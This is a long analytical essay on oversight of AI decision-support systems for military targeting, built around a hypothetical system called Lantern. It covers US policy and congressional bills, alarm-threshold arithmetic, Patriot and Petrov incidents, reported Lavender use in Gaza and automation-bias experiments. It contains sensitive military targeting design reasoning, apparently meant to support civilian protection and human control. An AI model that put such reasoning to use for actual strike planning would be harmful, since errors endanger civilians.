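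The memorandum sets a general policy that all AI in national security must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not direct the Pentagon to bring decision support under Directive 3000.09. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Including outcomes improves on the governable principle, because a strike on the wrong building is a bad outcome even if the software ran as designed.

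The memorandum's definition of robustness includes maintaining a level of performance "outside intended operating conditions." This could lead designers to treat a model as robust because it keeps producing confident nominations in unfamiliar terrain, when the safer response is to stop nominating and tell the crew why. The definition is compatible with that response if "a level of performance" can mean a reduced one, such as a simple alarm with fixed rules.

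Another clause requires the government to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which personnel depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This supports fail-operational design, because a threat-warning system that its supplier can shut down remotely is not fail-operational. However, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission before changing the model. The armed forces therefore need their own off switch and an official who can approve an urgent correction at any hour.

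A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that rapidly rewriting the directive would pose to American troops and allies. He asked what the Pentagon would do to offset those risks if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the human judgment of commanders and operators. A weakness of any directive as a safeguard is that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise it without the approval of Congress, as Tsotniashvili notes in Small Wars Journal (2026).

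### Proposals in Congress

Members of both chambers tried to put some of these requirements into the annual defense authorization bill. Section 1524 of the House proposal addresses the gap most directly. It would make the Pentagon extend its policy to AI that recommends, supports or would "materially influence" decisions about using force. Its examples include operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and engagement recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change." He said conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to reconstruct how an AI system reached its plan.

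William Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supported oversight in the same article but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved. His concern is a good reason to write requirements in terms of what the system must do, such as keeping unverified nominations off the strike list. That rule still applies when the model improves, whereas a fixed accuracy figure might become obsolete.

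The Senate version is more detailed. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that section 1647 covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. The section would sort systems into two risk tiers, each with a required level of human judgment, and create a repository of failures for developers to learn from. It would also require training in how to question, override and disengage a system's output. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* adds that the draft would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change it alone.

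Some of the Senate wording fits decision support badly. It requires that commanders and operators be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system," but Lantern's nomination function uses no force. To comply in any useful sense, Lantern's designers would have to provide a way to stop a strike that another unit is carrying out based on a Lantern recommendation. The law of armed conflict already implies that approval must be revocable in this way.

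A separate House bill, introduced in July by two Democrats and a Republican, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This requirement is close to the treaty duty to verify, and it would stop an officer from confirming one model's output with another's. But a database maintained by hand may contain the same outdated entry that caused the model's error, so Lantern's rule requires a source that is both separate and recent.

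A Just Security article finds that the proposals concentrate on the final decision to use force and barely cover the risks that AI introduces earlier, when staff develop and nominate targets. They also do not address pace. The article cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That averages one target about every three minutes, and the duty to verify applies to each.

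The two chambers had to reconcile their versions, and the December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) appears to be the compromise. The AI provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that becomes law.

### The September hearing and the UN talks

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that they were concerned about more than weapons that select and engage targets themselves. This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026),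 which includes decision-support systems among the technologies at issue. The announcement lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two smaller research centers. The commission can hold hearings but cannot advance legislation.

Like the Pentagon's directive, the international negotiations on autonomous weapons don't cover decision support. The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which met again in Geneva around the start of September, works by consensus on the elements of a possible agreement, and its mandate is limited to weapons. Newer UN discussions cover military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for the informal exchanges in June, describes militaries as bringing AI into the choice of targets and weapons and into judgments about likely civilian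 casualties. Those are decision-support functions, but the informal exchanges create no obligations, so for now the binding international rules for a system like Lantern are the older ones on doubt, verification and cancellation.

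## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed threats

Lantern's threat-warning function scores each track, meaning each object the radar follows, by how closely it resembles an attacker. Somebody has to choose the score at which the alarm sounds, but the legal rules on doubt, verification and cancellation contain no numbers. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the early 1950s, offers a way to choose it.

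### Why some errors are unavoidable

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain the theory with a test for the eye disease glaucoma. In their illustration, pressure ranges from 0 to 40 units in normal eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased eyes. A reading of 5 can only come from a normal eye and a reading of 45 only from a diseased one, but a reading of 25 can come from either. A doctor who treats readings of 30 and above as positive will miss diseased eyes that read below 30 and raise false alarms for normal eyes that read 30 or above.

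Aircraft overlap in the same way, since an airliner can fly toward a warship and fail to answer the radio. Better sensors and training data reduce the overlap but don't remove it. A report on software for airport screening and no-fly lists from CREATE (2022), a research center at the University of Southern California, says that the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is. Engineers who improve a detector's accuracy therefore still have to decide which of the remaining errors they prefer.

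The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a detector's hit rate and false alarm rate at each possible threshold. The hit rate, on the vertical axis, is the share of threats that trigger an alert. The false alarm rate, on the horizontal axis, is the share of harmless objects that trigger one. With a very strict threshold, both rates are near zero, at the bottom left. As the threshold drops, the curve climbs steeply at first because the objects that look most hostile trigger alerts first, and most of them are threats. It then flattens as each further drop adds alerts for few threats and many harmless objects, until the detector alerts on everything at the top right.

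A better detector has a higher curve. The area under it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect detection, and equals the probability that the detector scores a random threat above a random harmless object. But the area doesn't determine which threshold to use. In an example from Swets and colleagues, one threshold for breast cancer finds 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of 100 healthy women, while a lower one finds 95 but wrongly flags 50. Choosing between them also requires knowing how common the disease is and how much harm each kind of error does.

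### Ten thousand tracks

Suppose Lantern follows 10,000 tracks, of which 20 are hostile, and its designers are considering two settings. Setting A has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Setting B has a hit rate of 99 percent and a false alarm rate of 8 percent. An analyst needs two minutes to check each alert.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks that trigger an alert | 18 | about 20 |
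| Harmless tracks that trigger an alert | about 100 | 798 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 15% | 2% |
| Time to check all alerts | about 4 hours | about 27 hours |

Setting A wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless tracks, yet 85 percent of its alerts are false. Harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 499 to 1, so even 1 percent of them is more than all the hostile tracks combined.

Published error rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying Hamas targets, made errors as much as 10 percent of the time. If that means 10 percent of the people it marked were the wrong people, then it was correct about 900 of every 1,000 it marked. But if it means the system marked 10 percent of all harmless people, then at Lantern's base rate the wrongly marked would outnumber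 the real targets by about 50 to 1.

Setting B also creates a queue. If the 10,000 tracks arrive evenly over a day, an alert comes in every 106 seconds, but each check takes 120. One analyst working without a break would end the day with about 100 alerts unchecked and a wait of more than three hours. A hostile track in that queue has triggered an alert, but nobody has checked it, so in practice it's a miss. Each false alarm therefore does more harm once the crew is at capacity, even before counting the effect on the reviewers' attention.

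### The rule for choosing a threshold

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence from a threat, divided by the probability of seeing it from something harmless. Suppose 60 percent of attackers fly low toward the port and don't answer the radio, and 3 percent of harmless aircraft do the same. This behavior then has a likelihood ratio of 20.

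The base rate, p, determines the odds that a track is hostile before anyone looks at the evidence. In the example p is 0.002, so those odds are 1 to 499. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is 20 for the silent, low-flying aircraft, gives odds of 20 to 499 after the evidence. An aircraft that looks this suspicious is therefore harmless about 25 times out of 26.

Staying silent has an expected cost, which is the probability that the object is a threat times the cost of a miss. Alerting also has one: the probability that the object is harmless times the cost of a false alarm. Lantern should alert when silence has the higher expected cost, which is the case when

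likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Swets and colleagues credit the general version of this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. The general version lists the benefits of correct decisions separately, while the shorter one includes them by defining each cost as how much worse a wrong decision is than a right one. The likelihood ratio at the threshold equals the slope of the ROC curve there, so the formula identifies one point on the curve.

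If a false alarm is 1/500 as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 499 × 1/500, or about 1. Lantern should then alert on any track whose evidence fits an attacker at least as well as it fits a harmless aircraft. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 499. The silent aircraft, at 20, would trigger an alert in the first case but is far below the threshold in the second.

The next table compares the total harm at several thresholds, using the harm from one false alarm as the unit. It assumes that the scores of hostile and harmless tracks follow two bell curves of equal width, with the distance between them estimated roughly from settings A and B.

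| Threshold | True alerts | False alerts | Harm if a miss costs 500 false alarms | Harm if a miss costs one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts at all | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Likelihood ratio of 499 | 11 | 2 | about 4,400 | 11 |
| Setting A | 18 | 100 | 1,100 | 102 |
| Likelihood ratio of 1 | 19 | 332 | about 660 | 332 |
| Setting B | 20 | 798 | about 900 | 799 |

The best threshold lies between A and B when misses are very harmful. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, using either A or B does more harm than having no detector.

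This is a good reason to distrust accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, because it counts both errors equally. A Lantern that never sounded an alarm would be right on 99.8 percent of the tracks, compared with 99 percent for setting A and 92 percent for setting B. A military buyer who picks the most accurate warning system may therefore get one that misses attacks. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for this kind of classifier at two of the three, where more than half the papers used it.

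Nobody can measure whether a missed missile is as bad as 500 false alarms, and some commands will refuse to name a figure. Swets and colleagues mention a simpler goal for such cases, which is to find as many threats as possible without exceeding the highest tolerable false alarm rate. Setting that limit still trades missed threats against false alarms. Moving from A to B catches 1.8 more attackers on average and adds about 700 false alarms, or roughly 390 for each attacker. A commander who chooses A over B has decided that catching one more attacker isn't worth 390 false alarms, and it is better to decide that knowingly.

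### Calibration

Many models output a probability instead of a likelihood ratio, which makes the rule simpler. The system should alert when the probability of a threat exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is 500 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2 percent. If they are equally harmful, it is 50 percent. The formula omits the base rate because a correct probability already accounts for it.

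The probability does have to be calibrated, meaning that if a model assigns 1,000 tracks a 5 percent chance of being hostile, about 50 of them are. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that assigned 0.2 percent to all 10,000 tracks would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish hostile tracks from the others.

A model can lose its calibration without any change to its code. Flores and colleagues' result for calibrated models assumes that the base rate is the same in training and use. Developers often break this assumption from the start, because real attacks are rare and a model learns more easily from a balanced set of examples. Suppose half the tracks in Lantern's training data were hostile. Because the starting odds were even, a score of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. At the port, where the odds start at 1 to 499, the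 same evidence raises them to only 9 to 499, so the true probability is 1.8 percent when the screen shows 90 percent.

Engineers can correct for this by dividing out the old odds and multiplying in the new ones, as long as attackers and harmless aircraft each still behave as they did in the training data. If either group has changed its behavior, the likelihood ratios are wrong, and updating the base rate won't fix them.

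Checking calibration in wartime is difficult because the truth is often unknown. Swets and colleagues warn against using a test's own results to decide which cases were positive, because the test is then partly scored against itself. This could easily happen with Lantern. If an analyst records a track as hostile mainly because Lantern flagged it, Lantern's calibration will look excellent in the log. Somebody has to use other sources to establish what a sample of the tracks really were, including tracks that never triggered an alert.

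### Patriot's traffic in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defense batteries faced a far lower base rate of threats than they were set up for. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. The batteries' operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. The board thought such a design would be needed under heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

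The formula shows how poor the match was. If half of all objects are enemy missiles, (1 − p)/p is 1. At 4,000 to 1 it is 4,000, so the evidence has to be 4,000 times as strong to justify the same decision. The ratio is only a rough guide, since it compares flights with engagements and one flight can appear on many radars. The board estimated that the 60 or so fire units deployed may have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. Software that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations would do so twice in two million. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, but they also shot down two coalition aircraft.

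The board suggested safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, among other measures. Almost everything inside such a corridor is friendly, so the threshold can be much higher there. The Army also separated its rules by type of object, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which attack radars, in automatic mode. This helps only when the software identifies the type correctly. In 2003 it classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, so the later rule alone would still have allowed automatic engagement.

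### Who sets the numbers

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that doctrine and rules of engagement should settle the balance between missed threats and wrongful identification before a system is deployed. He thinks operators under time pressure cannot strike that balance consistently. He gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after a report has linked a threat to one.

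A tired crew should not be deciding in the middle of the night how many false alarms to accept to avoid losing a ship. The base rate, however, depends on local facts that doctrine writers don't have. If soldiers are looking for a particular white van, the one they see has a one-in-three chance of being the right one in a village with three white vans, but a one-in-3,000 chance in a city with 3,000. A sensible division of labor is for commanders to fix the cost ratio between false alarms and missed threats in advance, and for a named intelligence officer to update the base rate on a schedule, with each change recorded.

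The officer should be careful about inferring safety from a quiet period. Before the attack on the Stark, 330 Iraqi missions had passed without incident, but that record is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one attack in 110 missions. At that rate, and with a false alarm 1/500 as harmful as a miss, the threshold for a warning would have been about 0.2, so the crew should have raised the alarm even on evidence that fitted a harmless flight somewhat better than an attack.

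### Separate thresholds for warning and engagement

The harm from a false positive depends on what happens next. It wastes two minutes if the next step is a brief check, but it may kill everyone on an airliner if the next step is a missile launch. Leaning toward false positives is therefore safe only where they lead to another check rather than a strike. Because the harms differ so much, a single threshold can't serve for both checks and strikes.

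Doctors have used two thresholds for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one probability above which a doctor should order a test and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without further testing. Below the lower one, the doctor does neither. The breast cancer thresholds of Swets and colleagues, a 2 or 5 percent chance of cancer, are reasonable because they lead only to another scan or a biopsy. A probability that low would not justify starting chemotherapy.

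Lantern already separates the alarm from the weapon, so it can have one threshold for warning and another for engagement. Below the warning threshold, a track stays on the display without an alarm. Between the two thresholds, the crew gets the alarm and tries to identify the object. Lantern presents the track to an officer as a possible target only above the engagement threshold.

If the two errors count as equally bad, the engagement threshold is a likelihood ratio of 499, which corresponds to a probability of 50 percent. That is too low for a planned strike under the legal rule on doubt. If a wrongful strike counts as ten times worse than a missed target, the threshold rises to 4,990 and the probability to 91 percent. The law doesn't set the factor of ten, so choosing it is also a decision for a commander with legal advice.

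The engagement threshold should also have a minimum that does not depend on the base rate, so that Lantern always requires a certain amount of evidence about the object itself, however dangerous the area. Suppose fighting reaches the port and one track in ten is now hostile. If false alarms and missed threats are weighted equally, the threshold falls from 499 to 9, and the silent, low-flying aircraft, at 20, becomes a target although nothing about it has changed. The arithmetic is correct if the new base rate is correct, but a crew in battle, like that of the Vincennes, may easily overestimate that rate.

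The gap between the thresholds is useful only while there is time for more checks. The medical thresholds account for the risks of the test, and in air defense the main risk is that the answer arrives too late. As a missile gets closer, fewer checks are useful, and the crew has to decide on what it knows. One way to gain time is to send an uncrewed platform closer for a better look before anyone fires, which the defense analyst Larry Lewis, quoted by Brookings, calls "tactical patience." If the object is hostile, the force may lose a drone but no crew. A miss then does less harm, so the engagement threshold can rise.

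### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The Soviet nuclear command separated warning from action in much this way, as the best-known false alarm of the Cold War shows. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) recounts that on the night of September 26, 1983, the computer at a satellite command center reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported to the next headquarters that the alarm was false. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

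Petrov's reasons fit the formula closely. He thought a surprise American attack was unlikely, so the base rate and the starting odds were low. A real attack would have involved far more missiles, so the evidence was improbable if the threat was real. The satellite system was new and known for false alarms, so the same evidence was quite probable if there was no threat. Those two probabilities gave a low likelihood ratio.

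Keating describes Petrov as the kind of person people imagine when they call for a human in the loop, and writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors. But according to Podvig, the alarm had already gone up the chain automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov added his judgment that it was false. At least three levels of assessment were above his command center, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022). If everyone at those levels had believed the alarm, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order. The threshold for issuing this command was not especially high because it launched nothing. The launch order itself required confirmation, typically the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

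Podvig concludes that the danger that night was "somewhat exaggerated." Some doubt remains because his evidence comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but other incidents also support his conclusion. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program on the live computer to impress a visiting official. Every higher command center received a warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army canceled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody began the launch procedure.

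A threshold that requires an actual explosion means absorbing the first hits. The Soviet Union could accept this because its planners expected enough weapons to survive. Under the assumptions in one document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would be left, but these could still destroy 80 targets. Hardened silos and spare command posts reduced the harm of responding late, so leaders could demand better evidence. A frigate has no such reserve. Russia may not keep the same margin today either. Its nuclear doctrine since 2020 has mentioned a response to reliable data on a missile launch, although Podvig doubts that the basic procedure has changed.

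### Independent evidence

The engagement threshold protects people only if the additional evidence it requires is independent of the evidence already collected. Podvig (1994) describes early-warning satellites and ground radars as two layers that detect missiles through different physical principles, so one cause is unlikely to produce errors in both. Unusual lighting, for example, can cause errors in a satellite's sensor but doesn't affect radar. The Soviet Union could not strictly follow this two-layer approach because it never completed its radar network.

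When two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. If the silent aircraft has a ratio of 20 and a separate infrared camera supplies a ratio of 30, the total is 600, which exceeds 499. But if the second source is another screen displaying the same radar data, the total is still 20. A crew that counts the same data twice will wrongly calculate 400. Swets and colleagues likewise note that including the same medical data twice artificially doubles its impact.

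A second check also has to be strong enough for the number of false alarms that reach it. Suppose Lantern's second check is fully independent and passes 95 percent of attackers and 5 percent of harmless aircraft. After setting A, it passes about 17 attackers and 5 harmless aircraft. After setting B, it passes about 19 attackers and 40 harmless aircraft. The lower alarm threshold catches two more attackers, but most of the tracks an officer sees as confirmed targets are harmless. For an alert that passes the second check to have even odds of being an attacker, the check needs a likelihood ratio of about 6 after setting A and 40 after setting B. This check's ratio is 19. Before lowering the alarm threshold, Lantern's designers would have to add a better sensor or a third source, or accept that an alert that passes the second check still isn't grounds to fire.

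## Designing the human review of each recommendation

An officer who reviews Lantern's recommendations acts as another detector, with a hit rate and a false alarm rate. The officer may approve a strike on a clinic because the software labeled it a command post (automation bias), or reject a correct recommendation out of distrust (algorithm aversion). *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, measures both errors as the share of the system's wrong calls that a person accepts and the share of its correct calls that the person rejects.

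These shares determine how much evidence an approval provides about the target. If the officer's error rates match those of Lantern's second check, an approval has the same likelihood ratio of 19. If the officer approves everything, the ratio is 1 and an approval provides no evidence.

### What a real check requires

A reviewer needs enough time to check each recommendation as well as read it. If finding and opening a recent image of the site takes 90 seconds, a 20-second review can't include that step. Designers can measure the time needed by giving analysts nominations that include some errors and recording how long they take to catch them without time pressure.

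The reviewer also needs evidence from outside the system. Lantern already requires a separate, recent source for each nomination, so it should open each nomination with the latest image from that source and show the image's date.

Authority to refuse means that a reviewer can stop a nomination without anyone else's agreement. A superior who still wants the strike has to take over the approval under their own name and record the reason.

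Refusing should also carry no penalty, but small design choices can create one by accident. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written paragraph, a tired reviewer will approve more. Counting approved targets per shift has the same effect. Lantern can require the same short entry for both decisions, and commanders can judge reviewers by rechecking a sample of their decisions instead of counting them.

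### Lavender in Gaza

The reported use of Lavender, the Israeli system for identifying suspected militants, did not meet most of these conditions. Abraham's *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, drew on accounts from six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting in the war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a score.

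One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. In a population that is half male, this check has a likelihood ratio of about 2. If 100 of every 1,000 people were marked by mistake and half of those were women, the check would catch 50 of the errors. It probably caught fewer, since the officer said the most common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man.

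The 90 percent figure also applied only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. The same officer said superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days with too few, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, so the share of errors would probably have risen above 10 percent.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that each strike needs its own assessment of expected civilian harm. According to UPI (2024), a spokesman said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every intelligence target. But in a later reply,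 quoted in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), the IDF said that Lavender creates "a recommendation for who the intelligence officer should look into," which is a form of decision support.

Part of the conflict arises because the IDF described what analysts must do, while the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The officers are anonymous, which makes their claims harder to check, and Meyer (2024) wrote in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* that Fortune could not verify them.

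The Washington Post later interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them also anonymous, who said that vetting a target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army reduced the required human-derived intelligence behind a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite this investigation in *What is Human in Judgment?* when they call the early reports of seconds-long reviews likely incorrect. The investigation only partly supports their claim, because the review seems to have varied a great deal and in some cases there was almost none.

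Lack of staff does not fully explain the short reviews. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target center, working around the clock. If 100 were on duty at any time, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 people in about eight days. They also had other targets to vet, but the calculation suggests that the pace was largely a choice.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes such hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. But if officers were ordered to adopt the list, their psychology was not the main problem. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, treating a procedure that requires staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants as a failure of the organization. Training individual officers to be skeptical would not fix this failure.

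### How often people accept wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on how people respond to advice they are free to refuse in a military task. It tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After answering, they received advice in most rounds from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

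Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answer 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on participants' knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 percent for those with the least background, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a beginner's overconfidence that fades with experience. The drop to 16 percent is less certain because few participants had that much background. The rates include both good and bad changes, so a lower rate is not necessarily better.

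Kahn and colleagues used the same task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent and 18.2 percent. The cadets were also better at the task, but they still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers controlled for practice scores.

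The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The 516 trials counted for the cadets roughly equal the total number of their easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but an operations center is a harder setting. The cadets answered a 12-minute survey, with no commander waiting for targets. They also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an officer using targeting software usually sees the recommendation first. The experiment could not test whether people overlook a threat because the system gave no alert. Better software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors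 when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### When most alerts are false

Engineers often set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "fail-safe approach" and says that it usually makes most alarms false, so operators respond more slowly or stop responding. The combined system of alarm and operator is therefore not fail-safe, even if the alarm by itself is.

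In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for system failures. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures, but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely, but it sounded for only 8 of the failures.

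The researchers scored how well each group distinguished failures from normal readings (higher is better). The group with no alarm scored 3.0, and the group with many false alarms did worse, scoring 2.0. The group whose alarm missed most failures scored 2.6, which was not reliably different from the no-alarm group's score. Everyone knew in advance which kind of error to expect, and people whose alarm often missed failures watched the gauge themselves.

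Despite the false alarms, students still accepted 93 percent of true alerts. But they also accepted 35 percent of the false ones, and they tracked the target less well than the group with the perfect alarm, even when their own alarm was silent. Research on drivers is also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to heed warnings, and others in which they made little difference.

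In Lantern's setting B, 98 percent of alerts are false, while in Dixon's experiment fewer than half were false. Suppose the high share of false alerts leads reviewers to dismiss 30 percent of true alerts under B, compared with 10 percent under A. Suppose also that they pass 5 percent of false alerts under either setting.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks that trigger an alert | 18 | about 20 |
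| Hostile tracks left after review | 16 | 14 |
| Harmless tracks that trigger an alert | about 100 | 798 |
| Harmless tracks left after review | 5 | 40 |

B, the more sensitive setting, now finds fewer threats than A and passes eight times as many harmless tracks. If A's reviewers keep dismissing 10 percent of the real threats it flags, B finds fewer threats than A once its own reviewers dismiss more than about 18 percent. The assumption that reviewers accept only 5 percent of false alerts may be optimistic. If they accepted false alerts as often as Dixon's students did, about 35 harmless tracks would get through under A and 279 under B.

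Research on searching for rare targets makes the 30 percent figure plausible. In an experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more when one image in ten or fewer contains a target. Professionals also miss rare targets, with miss rates as high as 30 percent among radiologists and 95 percent among baggage screeners. For comparison, threats make up 15 percent of alerts under setting A and 2 percent under setting B. The comparison is imperfect because Lantern shows the reviewer which track to examine, while the people in these experiments had to search a whole image.

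People may miss rare targets more because their attention wanders than because they are careless about evidence. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. If its conclusion is right, telling reviewers to be more careful will not help much.

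People are even less likely to find the threats that Lantern misses. Under setting A, two of the roughly 9,900 tracks that triggered no alert are hostile. Analysts should still look at the raw data, but a second sensor has a better chance of finding those two.

### Remedies and their evidence

Graded alerts are among the better-supported remedies. The system gives a red alert when the evidence is strong and an amber one when it is weak, instead of the same alarm for both. In an experiment with 60 volunteers in a simulated chemical plant, those given graded alerts trusted the system more, made fewer errors in responding to it and did better at a second task than those given single-level alerts. Other experiments have had less consistent results.

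Lantern could use setting A's threshold for red alerts and B's for amber ones. The red group would contain 18 threats among about 118 tracks. The amber group would contain about 2 threats among 700, or 0.26 percent, barely above the base rate of 0.2 percent. People would probably review such a group badly, so Lantern should send amber alerts to an automatic check by another sensor and show the crew only the tracks that pass it.

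*Transparent systems, opaque results* found that showing how a system reached its answer had no significant benefit when the system was wrong. Participants followed its bad advice 61 percent of the time with the added transparency and 51 percent without it. Showing uncertainty can also mislead the reviewer if the score is badly calibrated, even if the display is clear. Simple facts about the evidence may be more useful. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that an adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that it was still in testing. Lantern should at least show how old the evidence is and whether it came from a person or an algorithm. According to the Post, senior Israeli commanders were not told whether evidence came from a person or an algorithm.

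A reviewer can also judge the evidence before seeing the machine's answer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared ways of presenting a computer's advice. In an "automatic" mode, people relied too heavily on the computer's marks. In a "confirm" mode, they missed fewer cancers than in the automatic mode, without raising more false alarms. The miss rate was 21 percent in the confirm mode and 32 percent in an "interactive" mode. This suggests that how advice is presented affects reviewers' accuracy, though evidence from cancer images may not carry over to targeting.

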